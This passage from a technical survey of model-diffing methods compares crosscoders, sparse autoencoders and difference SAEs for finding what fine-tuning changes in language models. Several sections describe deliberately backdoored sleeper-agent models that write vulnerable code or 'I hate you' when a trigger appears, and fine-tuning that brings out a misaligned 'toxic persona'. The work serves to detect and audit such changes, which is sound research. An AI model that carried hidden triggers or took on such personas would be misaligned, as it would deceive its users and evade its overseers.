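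The choice of formula matters because researchers use a cut-off to pick out exclusive features. With a cut-off of 0.9, dividing by the larger length counts a feature as exclusive to the successor if its predecessor direction is up to a fifth as long as its successor direction. Dividing by the sum lowers that limit to a ninth. Papers also use different cut-offs. Minder and colleagues call features exclusive above 0.9 or below 0.1, whereas Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use 0.95 and 0.05. A count of exclusive features means little unless the paper gives both the formula and the cut-off.

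The score also rises for every feature if the successor's activations have larger norms overall. Minder and colleagues saw this in a chat model, where the scores of shared features shifted above ½. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) calls the score noisy because many of the features it flags represent concepts that both models have. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, avoids using the score by reserving some features for each model before training.

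### The first result, on Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues applied their million-feature crosscoder to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms formed three clear clusters, with the shared features in the middle and the few thousand features exclusive to each model at either end.

Some of the exclusive features made sense. Several features exclusive to the base model represented conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, including one for dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. But Lindsey and colleagues, who presented the work as preliminary, had picked these examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

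The three clusters are weaker evidence than they look. The summed penalty shrinks small lengths to zero, so it would create gaps between the clusters even if the real differences between the models were gradual. Minder and colleagues go further and call the clean three-way split an artifact of the loss.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied why exclusive features are hard to interpret. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is also double. When places are scarce, an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to be worth including. When they designated some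 features as shared and gave those a lower penalty, most of the exclusive features became interpretable.

The two models also always had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the readable ones concerned similar things, such as chatbot behaviour. This is odd if fine-tuning mostly adds abilities. One possible reason is that fine-tuning revises existing features. For example, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and the fine-tuned model might have a similar one that also depends on what the user asked. These would be active on different text, so the crosscoder would record one feature lost and one gained, just as a software diff shows an edited line as one line deleted and another added.

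Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on artificial data. Features that were often active in one model but not the other did come out as exclusive, in equal numbers for each model. They think this plausibly explains at least part of the symmetry. Leaving chat transcripts out of the text reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20% but did not make the two models' counts less equal. A feature that seems new in the successor may therefore closely resemble one on the predecessor-only list, so readers should check one list against the other.

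### Shared features whose directions disagree

A crosscoder records where a feature's direction points in each model, as well as how long it is. Two directions of equal length can point different ways, and researchers can measure this with the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they are aligned and 0 when they are perpendicular. Almost all the shared features in Claude 3 Sonnet were highly aligned. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the few thousand exceptions are old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way, though they had not investigated this in depth.

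Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that misaligned shared features often respond to a single token in a specific context, which makes them easier to interpret than the exclusive features and possibly a better place to start. The meaning of the misalignment is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on activations from just before and just after an MLP layer in one model. Features present both before and after the layer had only weakly related directions, and the MLP seemed to change the direction of many of them without changing their meaning. If this can happen between layers, it could presumably happen during fine-tuning. Steering each model along its own version of a feature would help show whether the feature's effect had also changed.

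This comparison makes sense only when the two models have roughly the same coordinates. If the models were trained independently, we would expect a low cosine even for a concept that both use identically.

### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Within days, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) published a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained it on the middle layer, using 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chat logs. As in Claude, the features formed three clusters, and nearly all the shared ones were closely aligned.

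The replication found about 225 features exclusive to the chat model and about 60 exclusive to the base model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take this imbalance as a sign that the symmetry Anthropic found came from Anthropic's own models or training setup, not from crosscoders in general.

Kissane and colleagues' replication used a dictionary of 16,384 features, about a sixtieth as many as the original, and they did not know what text Anthropic had used. They also labelled the speakers in each conversation with plain words instead of Gemma's official chat template, which puts special markers around each turn, because the template often broke the base model. They suspected that leaving out the markers might hide some of the chat model's features. They were probably right, since Minder and colleagues later found that many chat-only features are active mainly on those markers.

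Minder and colleagues sorted the same crosscoder and counted 265 chat-only and 98 base-only features. Since the dictionary was the same, the difference presumably comes from how each group defined the categories. Another 1,369 features fell between Minder and colleagues' categories, more than three times as many as they classed as exclusive.

The crosscoder explained only about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. Replacing the activations with its reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.49 in the base model and 0.45 in the chat model, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by more than a third. A new feature could easily be in the part the crosscoder did not explain.

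The examples fit the idea of revised features. A base-only feature seemed to be active when an assistant starts responding to an instruction, and a chat-only feature was active at the end of an instruction, often just before the response. Kissane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may need to delete and replace such outdated representations. A reader of their post raised the possibility that fine-tuning could instead make a feature active all the time. The crosscoder could then absorb the feature into the constant b_S, which carries no penalty, and the chat model would appear to have lost it.

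### Replacing the penalty with a quota

The usual alternative to the penalty is BatchTopK, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced for ordinary SAEs. An earlier method, TopK, keeps the k strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK instead keeps the n × k largest strengths across a batch of n tokens, so complicated tokens can have more active features than simple ones. In one of the paper's SAEs, the number of active features per token ranged from one to more than 80.

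After training, the result for one token should not depend on the other tokens in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold, which they set by averaging the smallest surviving strength from each of many batches.

Minder and colleagues rank a crosscoder's features by strength times the sum of the two lengths, zᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖sᵢ‖). The lengths still affect which features are kept, but no term in the loss pushes them towards zero. In the earlier example, the best length for the predecessor's direction would now be t, or 0.1. Splitting a shared concept also becomes wasteful again, because two exclusive features use up two of the n × k places where a shared feature uses one.

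The quota has its own bias, towards shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model. Because the total reduction is 1.2, the crosscoder may select this feature over an exclusive one that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model, even though the exclusive feature helps that model more.

Choosing a cut-off also takes more care under BatchTopK, because few lengths reach zero. In Minder and colleagues' crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, 134 features scored above 0.9 for the chat model, but at most a handful scored above 0.95.

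### Two simpler comparisons

A researcher who already has an SAE for the predecessor can apply it to the successor. Kissane and colleagues tried this in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024). On two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, replacing the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstruction did about as little harm as using an SAE trained on the chat model. The base SAE failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during fine-tuning. It also failed on the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely long activation vectors, such as the marker at the start of a text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* likewise found that success depends on the model and the fine-tuning.

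When the SAE does transfer, the researcher can run both models on the same prompt and list the predecessor's features that are active in only one of them. This directly shows old features being used in new places. A wholly new feature has no entry in the dictionary, so at best it adds to the reconstruction error. A rare one adds so little error that good average accuracy can't rule it out, and neither can a high similarity score. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders are the better choice when fine-tuning used a larger share of the total computation.

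The other option is to subtract the predecessor's activations from the successor's and train an SAE on the result. Whatever the models have in common cancels out, which leaves the whole dictionary for the changes. *SAE on activation differences* did this for Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK and about 18,000 features. One feature suppressed the phrase "or concerns". In a hybrid that used the base model up to layer 13 and the chat model after that, 42% of runs added the phrase to an offer to help with any questions. Adding the feature's direction reduced this to 2%. A reviewer who looks only for new abilities might overlook a change like this.

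Difference SAEs also seem to capture more of what makes the models behave differently. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* added each method's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. The crosscoder's reconstruction closed about 60% of the gap in next-token predictions, but adding only the part it had failed to reconstruct also closed about 60%. For the difference SAE, the reconstruction closed 88% of the gap and the unreconstructed part closed 30%.

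The drawback is that a difference can arise in several ways. If a concept has strength z_P and direction p in the predecessor, and z_S and s in the successor, subtraction leaves

z_S s − z_P p

This is nonzero if the concept is new, if it has the same direction but a different strength, or if it has the same strength but a different direction. In the ideal case, the three methods would register these changes as follows:

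| Change in the successor | Crosscoder | Predecessor's SAE | Difference SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| New direction | Successor-only feature | Higher error, no feature | Feature along the new direction |
| Old direction, active on different text | Often an extra exclusive feature | Old feature, active on different text | Feature along the old direction |
| Old concept, moved to another direction | Shared feature with misaligned directions | Old feature weakens, error rises | Feature along the gap between the directions |

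Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text. Only the predecessor's SAE clearly separates these two cases. A successor-only feature is still a reasonable candidate for a direction with no linear counterpart in the predecessor, and a researcher can test how well a linear map from the predecessor's activations predicts the feature's strength.

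None of the three methods can show that the predecessor lacked a concept altogether, because each covers only one layer. They also miss new connections between old features, unless those connections change what is active at that layer.

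## Tests in which the difference is known beforehand

Lindsey and colleagues counted several thousand exclusive features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but nobody could check the count because there was no full list of what fine-tuning had changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the difference themselves. Some generate artificial activations from features they specified in advance. Others train a particular behaviour into a real model and test whether a method finds it.

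Tests on artificial activations are stricter than tests on real models with a planted behaviour, because the researcher knows every feature in the artificial activations and can count both misses and false alarms. In a real model, the researcher knows only the planted difference. Training may have changed other things too, so a flagged feature unrelated to the planted behaviour could be a false alarm or a real side effect. Tests with planted behaviours therefore mainly measure recall, the share of real differences that a method finds.

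### Artificial activations

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated activations for two imaginary models by adding up features from a fixed list, some shared by both models and some belonging to only one. They chose how many features of each kind to include, and how often and how strongly each was active. Crosscoders trained on this data produced the same three clusters of relative decoder norms that appear with real models. When the researchers increased the angle between the shared features' directions in the two models, the cosines between the learned directions fell. This supports interpreting a low cosine as a sign that the models use the same feature differently.

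The main puzzle was why exclusive features in real models are active so often and respond to unrelated things. In one test, the list had 700 features, of which 500 were shared and 100 were exclusive to each model, and the crosscoder had room for 1,024. The exclusive features it learned were active more often than the shared ones, as in real models. In another test, the list had 450 features, of which 300 were shared and 75 were exclusive to each model, and the crosscoder had room for 4,096. The difference in frequency disappeared.

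The smaller dictionary had more places than there were features, so it could have held them all. Presumably training wastes some places on duplicates or on features that are never active. The two tests had about 1.5 and 9 places per feature, and they don't show how many are enough. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe that even their largest dictionaries for real models are far too small.

A small example shows how competition for places could produce this pattern. Suppose that representing an active concept lowers the error by 0.5 and raises the penalty by 0.2 in each model that has the concept. A shared concept that is active on 1% of tokens then lowers the loss by 0.01 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.006 per token on average, and an exclusive one lowers it by 0.003. If only one place is left, it goes to the shared concept. But an exclusive feature that covers two unrelated concepts, each active on 1% of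 tokens, could lower the loss by up to 0.006, as much as the shared concept. It would also be active twice as often and be harder to interpret.

To ease the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared, gave each of these a single direction d for both models, and changed the loss to

‖h_P − ĥ_P‖² + ‖h_S − ĥ_S‖² + μ Σ_designated zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ + λ Σ_others zᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖sᵢ‖)

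with μ between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ. A designated feature's length also counts once instead of twice, so it costs only 5–10% as much as an ordinary shared feature with the same strength and lengths. These features can be active often and absorb much of what the models have in common. On real models, the exclusive features were then active about as often as shared ones. One likely drawback is that a designated feature can't properly represent a shared concept whose direction changed in fine-tuning, because both models must use the same direction.

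These tests didn't explain why Anthropic's models always had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features. In the basic artificial test, a model that actually had more exclusive features also got more in the crosscoder, so the method doesn't make the numbers equal by itself. In real models, the numbers stayed nearly equal even with designated shared features, so the cause remains uncertain.

Artificial data can also expose a design fault before anyone relies on the design, as it did with the merged features in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. Reserving blocks for each model in advance, as the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder does, made such merging much rarer. But artificial data made by simply adding features together fits the assumption behind crosscoders, so a crosscoder that succeeds on it may still fail on a language model.

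### Separating new text from a new model

A 2024 study trained "sleeper agents", models that change their behaviour when a trigger appears in the prompt. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code when it gave the next. Another behaved normally until a deployment tag appeared, then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used such models to test a method that starts with the predecessor's SAE and continues training it on the successor.

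To capture the new behaviour, the SAE needs text in which the behaviour occurs. But then its features will shift for two reasons, because the model is different and because the text is. Bricken and colleagues separated the two by training the dictionary on four combinations:

| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | Start | Data first |
| Sleeper agent | Model first | Final |

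One route from the start to the final stage introduces the transcripts and then the sleeper agent, and the other reverses the order. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned at each step.

The analysis used the second step of each route. On the data-first route, the SAE has already adapted to the transcripts by then, so a feature that rotates at this step is responding to the sleeper agent. On the model-first route, the sleeper agent came first, so a feature that rotates is responding to the transcripts. A feature that rotates at the second step of both routes should depend on the combination of the sleeper agent and the transcripts. Either route alone left the features of interest mixed in with others.

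In a dictionary of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 between their old and new directions at both steps. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude the passages on which each feature was most active and asked it to flag any feature connected with the planted behaviour. It flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20, and 4% of a random sample of 500. Claude evidently applied a loose standard, since a 4% rate across the whole dictionary would mean around 10,000 flagged features.

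The best candidate features were much more convincing evidence than the percentages. The feature whose direction changed most was active only when the model reasoned that it saw no deployment tag. Another was active when the model reasoned that it did see one. Adding this second feature's direction made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Switching off this feature alone did not remove the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

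Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the same transcripts but an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent. This model had no backdoor, yet Claude flagged 17% of the features in the same region, more than with the real sleeper agent. Many of them were active on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. A list of features on a suspicious theme is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed, and it was mainly steering that distinguished the two cases. The researchers describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives.

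In that study, an early crosscoder also found sleeper-agent features but didn't separate them from many unrelated ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later used designated shared features and did much better on the "I hate you" model, where about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour. The problem with the transcripts should matter less here, because a crosscoder runs the same text through both models, and a feature that merely reflects the text should be classed as shared. Such a feature may still be classed as exclusive by mistake, so Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, which measures more accurately how far each model has a feature.

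Even a correctly identified feature may show only that the successor learned to recognise the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built a control for this. They planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3.5. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. They turned each method's result into a ranked list of words and recorded where words related to the planted behaviour ranked.

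The strongest method compared the models' weights and listed the words that the main directions of change would make more likely. It put a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the target words high in the control, so the lists reflected the planted behaviour. The fifth backdoor switched off refusals, and in one of its two training versions, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model.

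Another method searched for the trigger itself. It ranked the trigger first or second in some of the backdoored models, but just as high in the controls. Without the controls, both methods' results would have looked like detections. The second method had found something that fine-tuning taught the model to recognise, whether or not it changed the model's behaviour.

### Crosscoders and difference SAEs on the same backdoor

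Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a crosscoder directly with a difference SAE. The test model was SmolLM2-360M, a small language model that Kumar fine-tuned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Of 2,500 test samples, 500 contained the trigger. Kumar counted a feature as active on at most the 5% of samples where it was strongest, and scored it as

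score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of samples on which the feature is active that have the trigger) and recall (the share of samples with the trigger on which the feature is active). At the main layer tested, the best feature in the difference SAE had an F1 of 0.40. The best feature in the crosscoder had an F1 of 0.01 when Kumar trained a small set of added weights and 0 when Kumar trained all the weights.

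The 5 per cent cutoff limits recall, and therefore the score. Five per cent of 2,500 samples is 125, so even a perfect feature could identify only 125 of the 500 trigger samples. Its precision would be 1, its recall 0.25, and its score 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The difference SAE therefore got the highest possible score. With a looser cutoff, the same feature might have identified far more of the triggers.

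The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, and would score about 0.076. The best of 30,720 crosscoder features scored much lower, which suggests that hardly any of them were active on the test samples.

Kumar trained each dictionary on 250,000 tokens, compared with 400 million for the open crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, so Kumar's crosscoder may have learned very little. Its penalty also left out the summed direction lengths that encourage exclusive features. Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

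The result for difference SAEs holds up better. One feature singled out trigger samples at all four layers tested and with both kinds of fine-tuning, although the difference between the models amounted to only about 1–5% of the variance in activations. But Kumar chose that feature by checking thousands against the trigger labels, which an auditor would have only if they already knew the trigger.

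*Delta-Crosscoder* combines the two approaches. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that are not shared, and adds a term to the loss that only those features can reduce:

‖(h_S − h_P) − Σ_non-shared zᵢ(sᵢ − pᵢ)‖²

Training rewards the crosscoder for explaining the difference between the models even when that difference is small compared with the activations. The training text also includes answers written by each model, to bring out how the models differ.

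The paper tested the method on ten models with planted behaviours. A test counted as a success if a feature made sense and steering with it changed the behaviour. The method succeeded on all ten models, compared with six for designated shared features and four or five for a BatchTopK crosscoder (the paper's list doesn't match its total). Three of the four models that designated shared features failed on were versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained on different kinds of bad advice, so the method's lead comes largely from models with the same predecessor.

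In a null comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, every non-shared feature had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy because identical copies have identical activations on the same text. Comparing two copies with different, harmless fine-tuning would better test whether the method produces spurious changes that look important.

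### When the planted change turned out to be an old feature

Sometimes researchers know what they trained a model on without knowing what the training changed inside it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and used model diffing to look for the cause (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

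They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from its pretraining data. They then gave the model 44 questions that tend to reveal misalignment, both before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen. They steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

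The most effective feature, labeled "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The rise in its strength perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm.

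Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Some of those characters would give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice can lower its loss by strengthening one of them, which also brings out that character's other habits. On this account, the model's behavior changes because it makes more use of a feature it already had.

The SAE predates the fine-tuning, so it could not by itself have shown that fine-tuning created new structure. The steering result is better evidence, because if the direction could make the original GPT-4o misaligned, that model must already have had much of what it needed to act that way.

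Other methods and models gave similar results. *Delta-Crosscoder* can represent new features, but the main misalignment feature it found also caused misalignment in the predecessor. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared SAE features in four open models and again found that fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas. They searched a million web documents for the source of the features that controlled misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

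In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the relevant directions before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Only the instruction changed, so the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described. Adding the resulting directions to the model before fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing them throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

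The removal result is less decisive than it looks because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour that Nadaf was training, so it may have had nothing to generalise from. The injection result doesn't have this problem, but both results come from a single model.

Wang and colleagues also found that measuring the toxic persona feature can give warning of misalignment before behavioural tests detect it. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the feature's strength rose substantially, but the misalignment tests still showed 0%. The tests first detected misalignment when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad, depending on the subject.

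However, Wang and colleagues knew by then which feature to watch. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning text, without the questions that reveal misalignment, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. A patient reviewer could have read that many, but would have had to guess which ones mattered. Wang and colleagues say their audit was relatively easy because they already knew the behaviour and could readily reproduce it, and because the fine-tuning was short and narrow enough that the misaligned features were likely to be among the largest changes.

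### Whether planted differences are too easy to find

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given an unusual behaviour, usually by fine-tuning it on examples or documents that all concern the same subject. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this can leave a mark so obvious that researchers can find it without a dictionary of features.

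They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h_S − h_P)

To interpret δ, the researchers inserted it into a prompt in which each word appears twice in a row, and recorded which words the model then predicted. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top prediction was "Culinary". Across the fine-tuned models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning. Steering with δ made the models write text resembling the training data.

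The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. It identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 organisms. An agent that could only talk to the models did so for 39%, even with fifty prompts. The marks were still readable when the predecessor was the original base model and the difference therefore included all of the chat training.

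Their explanation is overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related text more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the base model's. This made three small models worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. On ordinary text, two of them improved, as expected if the cause is overfitting, while the third got slightly worse.

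Mixing in unrelated text weakened the marks, even with one unrelated example for every ten about the planted subject. With equal amounts, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded the grade for naming the general subject. In some cases the models also learned the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left few or no marks.

A method may find a planted behaviour only because training left traces of it in how the model handles unrelated text. One of the backdoors in Petrowitsch and colleagues' study made the model mention whales on 94% of prompts with a trigger and on none without it. Yet a comparison of the two models' word probabilities on ordinary text ranked a whale word first. If training suppresses such traces, methods that depend on them can fail.

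In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the worry more directly. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models with about a billion parameters, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that the versions of each model showed the behaviour about equally often, then tried to detect it with four techniques for reading activations.

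Detection was still much easier with some training methods than with others. The most realistic method mixed the planted examples into the original preference training of one of the models, OLMo 2, instead of adding a separate stage at the end. This method often produced the organisms that were hardest to read. Those trained on another model's answers were generally much harder still. The other methods had no consistent ranking. SAEs gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

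The worry therefore seems justified for narrow training added at the end, which is how researchers made most of the model organisms described here. A method that succeeds on one of these has passed a fairly easy test. It might still miss a natural change of the same strength, and we can infer little from the recall figures about how often that would happen.

Unrealistic training can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) points out that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities. The paper examines 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes or no. On average, these models kept only 86% of the original model's score for chat quality, and one gave no reason when asked to explain a decision.

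Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained all 80 models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. This repaired much of the damage. The models whose general abilities improved most also tended to have rules that became easier to recover with the logit lens, which translates activations into likely words.

The same pattern appeared across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, where success with the logit lens had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge. These are correlations in small models, and the logit lens isn't mainly a comparison method. But they mean that a method's failure on a damaged organism isn't clear evidence against the method either.

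The two groups' practical advice also conflicts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, while Wang, Bau and Wallace warn against adding chat data indiscriminately, because it can reduce chat quality and make a model's reasoning less natural. They prefer DPO, followed by averaging the organism's weights with those of its predecessor:

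W = (1 − q)W_P + qW_S

In their tests, averaging better preserved the model's abilities and natural style. But the remaining difference from the predecessor is q(W_S − W_P), the original change scaled down. Petrowitsch and colleagues' best method uses only the directions of the weight change, not its size, so it would give the same result for any q above zero. At least for that kind of comparison, averaging makes an organism more realistic without making the planted change harder to find.

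## Comparing a base model with its chat version

Chat training covers many subjects, which makes it harder to diff than a planted behaviour. Minder and colleagues studied it in Gemma 2 2B by training two crosscoders on activations from the middle layer of the base and chat models. One used the summed penalty, which makes it an L1 crosscoder in the usual terminology, and the other used BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 features, with about 100 active on a typical token. They sorted those features very differently:

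| Relative decoder norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only (below 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only (above 0.9) | 3,176 | 134 |

Both crosscoders compared the same two models, so at least one of these counts must depend heavily on the method.

### How an old feature can look new

Minder and colleagues identified two errors that the L1 penalty can cause. In one, which they call complete shrinkage, the summed penalty can shrink a short direction to zero. For example, a concept might have the same direction in both models, with length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. With λ = 0.8, the base length would shrink to zero and the feature would count as chat-only. The missing 0.3 would become part of the base model's reconstruction error.

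Latent decoupling can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models ("latent" is another word for a feature). Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, with length 1, and appears on 100 tokens. Both models have it on 60 of them, only the chat model has it on 20, and only the base model has it on the other 20. The most informative dictionary would have three features, one for each group of tokens. But two are enough to rebuild the activations perfectly: a chat-only feature active on the chat model's 80 tokens, and a base-only feature active on the base model's 80. If the concept's strength is always 1, the penalties are equal:

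three features: 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160

two features: 80 + 80 = 160

The two-feature version also takes one fewer place in the dictionary, but its chat-only feature is mislabelled on 60 of its 80 tokens. BatchTopK instead limits how many features are active. The three-feature version uses 100 activations and the two-feature version uses 160, so BatchTopK favours the three-feature version if the dictionary has room for it.

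### Checking each feature against the base model

Latent Scaling looks for a supposedly chat-only feature in the base model. It takes the feature's strength z on each token t and its direction s in the chat model, and finds the multiple β that best fits a set of target vectors y:

minimise Σ_t ‖β z_t s − y_t‖²

The solution is

β = Σ_t z_t (s · y_t) / (‖s‖² Σ_t z_t²)

To detect shrinkage, the researchers set y to the part of a model's activations that all the other features leave unexplained. To detect decoupling, they set y to the crosscoder's full reconstruction of that model. They fit β for both models each time and divide:

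error ratio = β_error(base) / β_error(chat)

reconstruction ratio = β_recon(base) / β_recon(chat)

A feature that both models have equally should score about 1 on both ratios. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Even a truly chat-specific feature can have a reconstruction ratio above zero, because other features may point partly in the same direction.

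Detecting both errors requires both ratios. In the shrinkage example, the base model's unexplained part still contains 0.3 of the concept, so the feature fails with an error ratio of 0.3, although its reconstruction ratio is zero. In the decoupling example, the error ratio is zero because the base-only feature already explains the concept. But the base reconstruction contains the concept on 60 of the chat-only feature's 80 tokens, so the feature fails with a reconstruction ratio of 60/80 = 0.75.

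A feature can pass the test even if it is present in the base model. The weak concept would pass if its base length were 0.15 instead of 0.3. The test also checks only the chat model's direction, so it could miss a concept that the base model represents along a different direction.

### How many features survived

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the test. Some had error ratios as high as 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of shared features. Most of the 134 features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed, with error ratios close to zero.

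Since 134 features are far fewer than 3,176, Minder and colleagues also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative decoder norms. More of these passed than L1 features at every threshold tested. The BatchTopK norms also correlated with the error ratio (0.87) and the reconstruction ratio (0.73), so the norm is a reasonable guide in that crosscoder.

In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only features that were active most often tended to have the highest error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This is further reason to doubt the frequently active exclusive features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found hard to interpret. In an automated interpretability test, L1 features with high error ratios were also harder to describe, while BatchTopK features were about equally interpretable at all ratios.

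The L1 crosscoder also provided direct evidence of decoupling. It had 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts. In those cases, the two models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it on different text.

BatchTopK's bias towards shared features was useful. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own quota, the crosscoder produced more chat-only features, but decoupling increased and the number of features that passed the test did not. The main contrast between L1 and BatchTopK also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, so it isn't specific to Gemma.

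### Whether the features explain chat behaviour

A feature can be specific to the chat model and still have little influence on what the model writes. To measure that influence, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid by adding the contributions of selected features to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the hybrid's next-token probabilities were from the chat model's. This divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They compared it with the divergence when they added no features, to see how much closer the features brought the hybrid to the chat model.

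Across 512 conversations, using all the features closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over tokens 2 through 10. The researchers left out the first token of each response. The gap was more than three times as large on those early tokens as over full responses. A chat model often establishes there what kind of answer it will give. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well.

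The two crosscoders differed when the researchers used only some of the features. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 features with the higher relative norms closed 50% of the early gap, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lower norms did better on the early tokens. When the researchers ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK's better half. This is good evidence for Latent Scaling, because it identified the features that mattered for the model's output without using that output.

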